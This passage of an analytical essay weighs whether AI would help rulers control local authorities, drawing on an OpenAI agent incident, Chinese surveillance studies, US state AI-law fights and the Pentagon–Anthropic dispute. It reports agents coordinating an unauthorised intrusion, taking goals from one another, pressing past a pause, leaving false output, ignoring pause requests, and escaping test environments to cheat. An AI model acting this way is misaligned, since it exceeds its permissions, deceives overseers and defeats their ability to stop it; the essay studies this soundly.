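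The episode also supports the worry that copies of one system will fail together. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, and a single internal research model was behind most of the rest. Not every copy took part. If OpenAI was running at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 in contact were no more than 6 percent of them, although more than half of the 1,200 joined the attack. That was still enough to cause an incident that OpenAI calls a "warning shot".

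The July agents took up goals from one another, which suggests a route to disloyalty besides failed training and secret loyalties. One agent recognised that the next step would do unauthorised harm, and paused. Another agent then posted a message to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. A ruler's AI clerk could likewise acquire a second master while it was working, even if no plotter had tampered with its training.

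OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, though it had records of it. The first unsanctioned message dates from 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of the activity later that month. But the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it on 20 July, ten weeks after the first message. The warning had reached someone in the organisation but not the people who needed it, and rulers are commonly surprised by their governors in the same way.

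Once people did look, they learned far more than any ruler could learn about a human conspiracy. The agents had written out much of their reasoning as they worked, and Axios reports that the outside team reconstructed events in six days. Agents had left deliberately false output in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, but the cases Greenblatt describes were easily noticed tests, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This partly supports the claim that AI agents would be easier to monitor than governors. This evidence would matter much less if later systems reasoned in ways people could not read, or learned to hide what they had done.

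OpenAI was also testing these models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so the episode may exaggerate how often such things happen in ordinary use. The agents were also undisciplined, and some ignored requests to pause and got in the way of others' work. The investigation covered only about a week of activity, and METR (2026) records that OpenAI supplied broader data in August after an earlier set proved incomplete.

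The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. So a ruler could not solve the problem just by switching suppliers. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training. A ruler whose police and tax offices all ran on one model could not quarantine it without losing both.

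### Cameras and protests

In the 2023 paper *AI-tocracy*, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used nearly three million government contracts to compare local governments' purchases of facial recognition in China during the 2010s with records of local unrest. They found that police bought more of the technology soon after protests in their area.

Places with cameras would therefore tend to be places with protests, whether or not the cameras worked. Beraja and his coauthors got round this by using the weather, because people are more likely to protest on a fine day than in heavy rain, and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had acquired more facial recognition. The companies that won police contracts also went on to produce more new software, including products for ordinary customers,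 so the government's demand for control helped build up the industry that supplied it.

This evidence suggests that AI can reduce unrest, at least while the unrest is local. But places that bought more facial recognition may also have had police who were better funded in other ways, and the weather data can't fully rule this out. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested at the same time against the government's pandemic restrictions, despite years of investment in cameras. The restrictions had given the whole country the same grievance, like the shared shock in the example of fifty provinces. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

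The study provides less evidence about controlling local authorities. In the formal example, the ruler saved money by using AI to monitor the governor. The cameras in the study monitored residents, and local police bought and ran them. A local government that can identify every protester is better at keeping order, but it can still decide what to tell Beijing. The technology may therefore have strengthened local officials at least as much as the central government.

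Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined one surveillance or policing system each in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They used public documents and journalists' investigations to follow each system from conception through procurement, testing and oversight. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected sharp differences. These features included the use of administrative records for policing, gaps in regulation, and officials who ignored rules meant to keep a person in charge of decisions.

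The comparison between centralised and fragmented systems bears directly on which kind of society is easier to control. Centralised systems often escaped formal oversight because they answered to security services or the military. Fragmented systems spread responsibility over so many organisations that it was hard to hold anyone to account. Hamilton and Madison hoped that dividing power among many local governments would make abuse easier to resist. But if many separate police forces buy their surveillance from one company, a usurper might be able to watch all their districts by taking over that company, even while the forces remained formally independent.

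Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public information in English, so they may have missed the most secretive ones. Their study of how governments build and use these systems shows that governments of many kinds already have the means to monitor people more closely. They did not measure whether people obeyed more as a result, so the study does not show how much control governments gain.

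### The states against Washington

An AI-equipped ruler would also have to overcome existing authorities. For more than a year, the American federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. This gives some idea of how local authorities respond when a central government tries to limit their power, although the federal government, unlike a newly dominant ruler, is constrained by elections and courts. When a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, lawyers call this preemption.

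Federal attempts to restrict AI laws in all the states at once had little success. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act that month. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

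The administration then proposed a national standard, and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the idea. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as already overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that, as of late November, none of the main attempts had become a statute.

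Pressure on one state at a time worked better. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how the bill passed a committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate's majority leader opposing it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled.

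These cases give some support to Madison's prediction about general encroachments and to Machiavelli's advice to deal with local powers separately. But two states are too few to settle either point, and Colorado's law had critics in Colorado as well as in Washington. The pressure also did not always last. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June with 69.5 percent of the vote, and Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

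Dealing with states separately is also slow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national rule, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. A task force that sues over them one by one has the same difficulty as a ruler with one army and many restless provinces. Cheap AI lawyers might help, but the states could use them too.

The November 2026 elections strengthened the states' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress and took six more governorships, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the subject, is rewriting it to override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law would.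 Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change by the end of November.

AI has not yet made local authorities irrelevant, either to the federal government or to the developers they regulate. But the laws the states have defended so far are modest. Most require developers to publish plans and report accidents, which would not stop a company from building an AI workforce or a president from buying one. The federal government also fought these laws with lawsuits, letters and grant money, so the episode can't show how many governors would hold firm against force.

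### The Pentagon and its supplier

A contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested the relationship between a state and a developer more directly. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Those two uses would matter most to a ruler who wanted to watch his population and do without human soldiers.

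On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. He formally did so on 3 March under two laws. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models in June and lifted them 18 days later.

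The courts disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" against the company (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the laws behind the two designations differ. The Washington majority read the law in its case as covering suppliers who create a risk without intending harm, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice.

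The majority's reasoning is relevant here because it concerns AI systems as agents. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send it updates.

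The dispute weakens the assumption that a state could simply acquire an obedient AI workforce. A model's developer may have already decided what it should refuse, and senior officials may not be able to change that. The refusals also differ from what Köbis and colleagues saw in their dice game, though one agency's complaint isn't enough to establish how often current models refuse. Anthropic later resolved the problems with the model, which suggests that some of them were unintended.

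The dispute supports the view that a developer is weak against an established state. The Pentagon told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems, without having to seize any computers, and it needed to win only one of the two cases. It also had other suppliers, and by May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified networks. Those companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, much as B gains in Weingast's game when the ruler robs only A.

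Still, the government did not get what it asked for. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged during the dispute. Seventeen former national security officials, in a brief supporting Anthropic, noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. They also warned that no developer could keep its safeguards if any safeguard might lead to a designation. If they are right, the lasting effect may be that other companies drop their conditions without ever going to court.

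The exclusion remained in force in November while Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The government urged them to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says they will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

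The Pentagon could withstand this dispute because eight other companies were willing to supply it. A head of state who had merged all AI development into one national project would have had no other supplier if the project's engineers or models refused.
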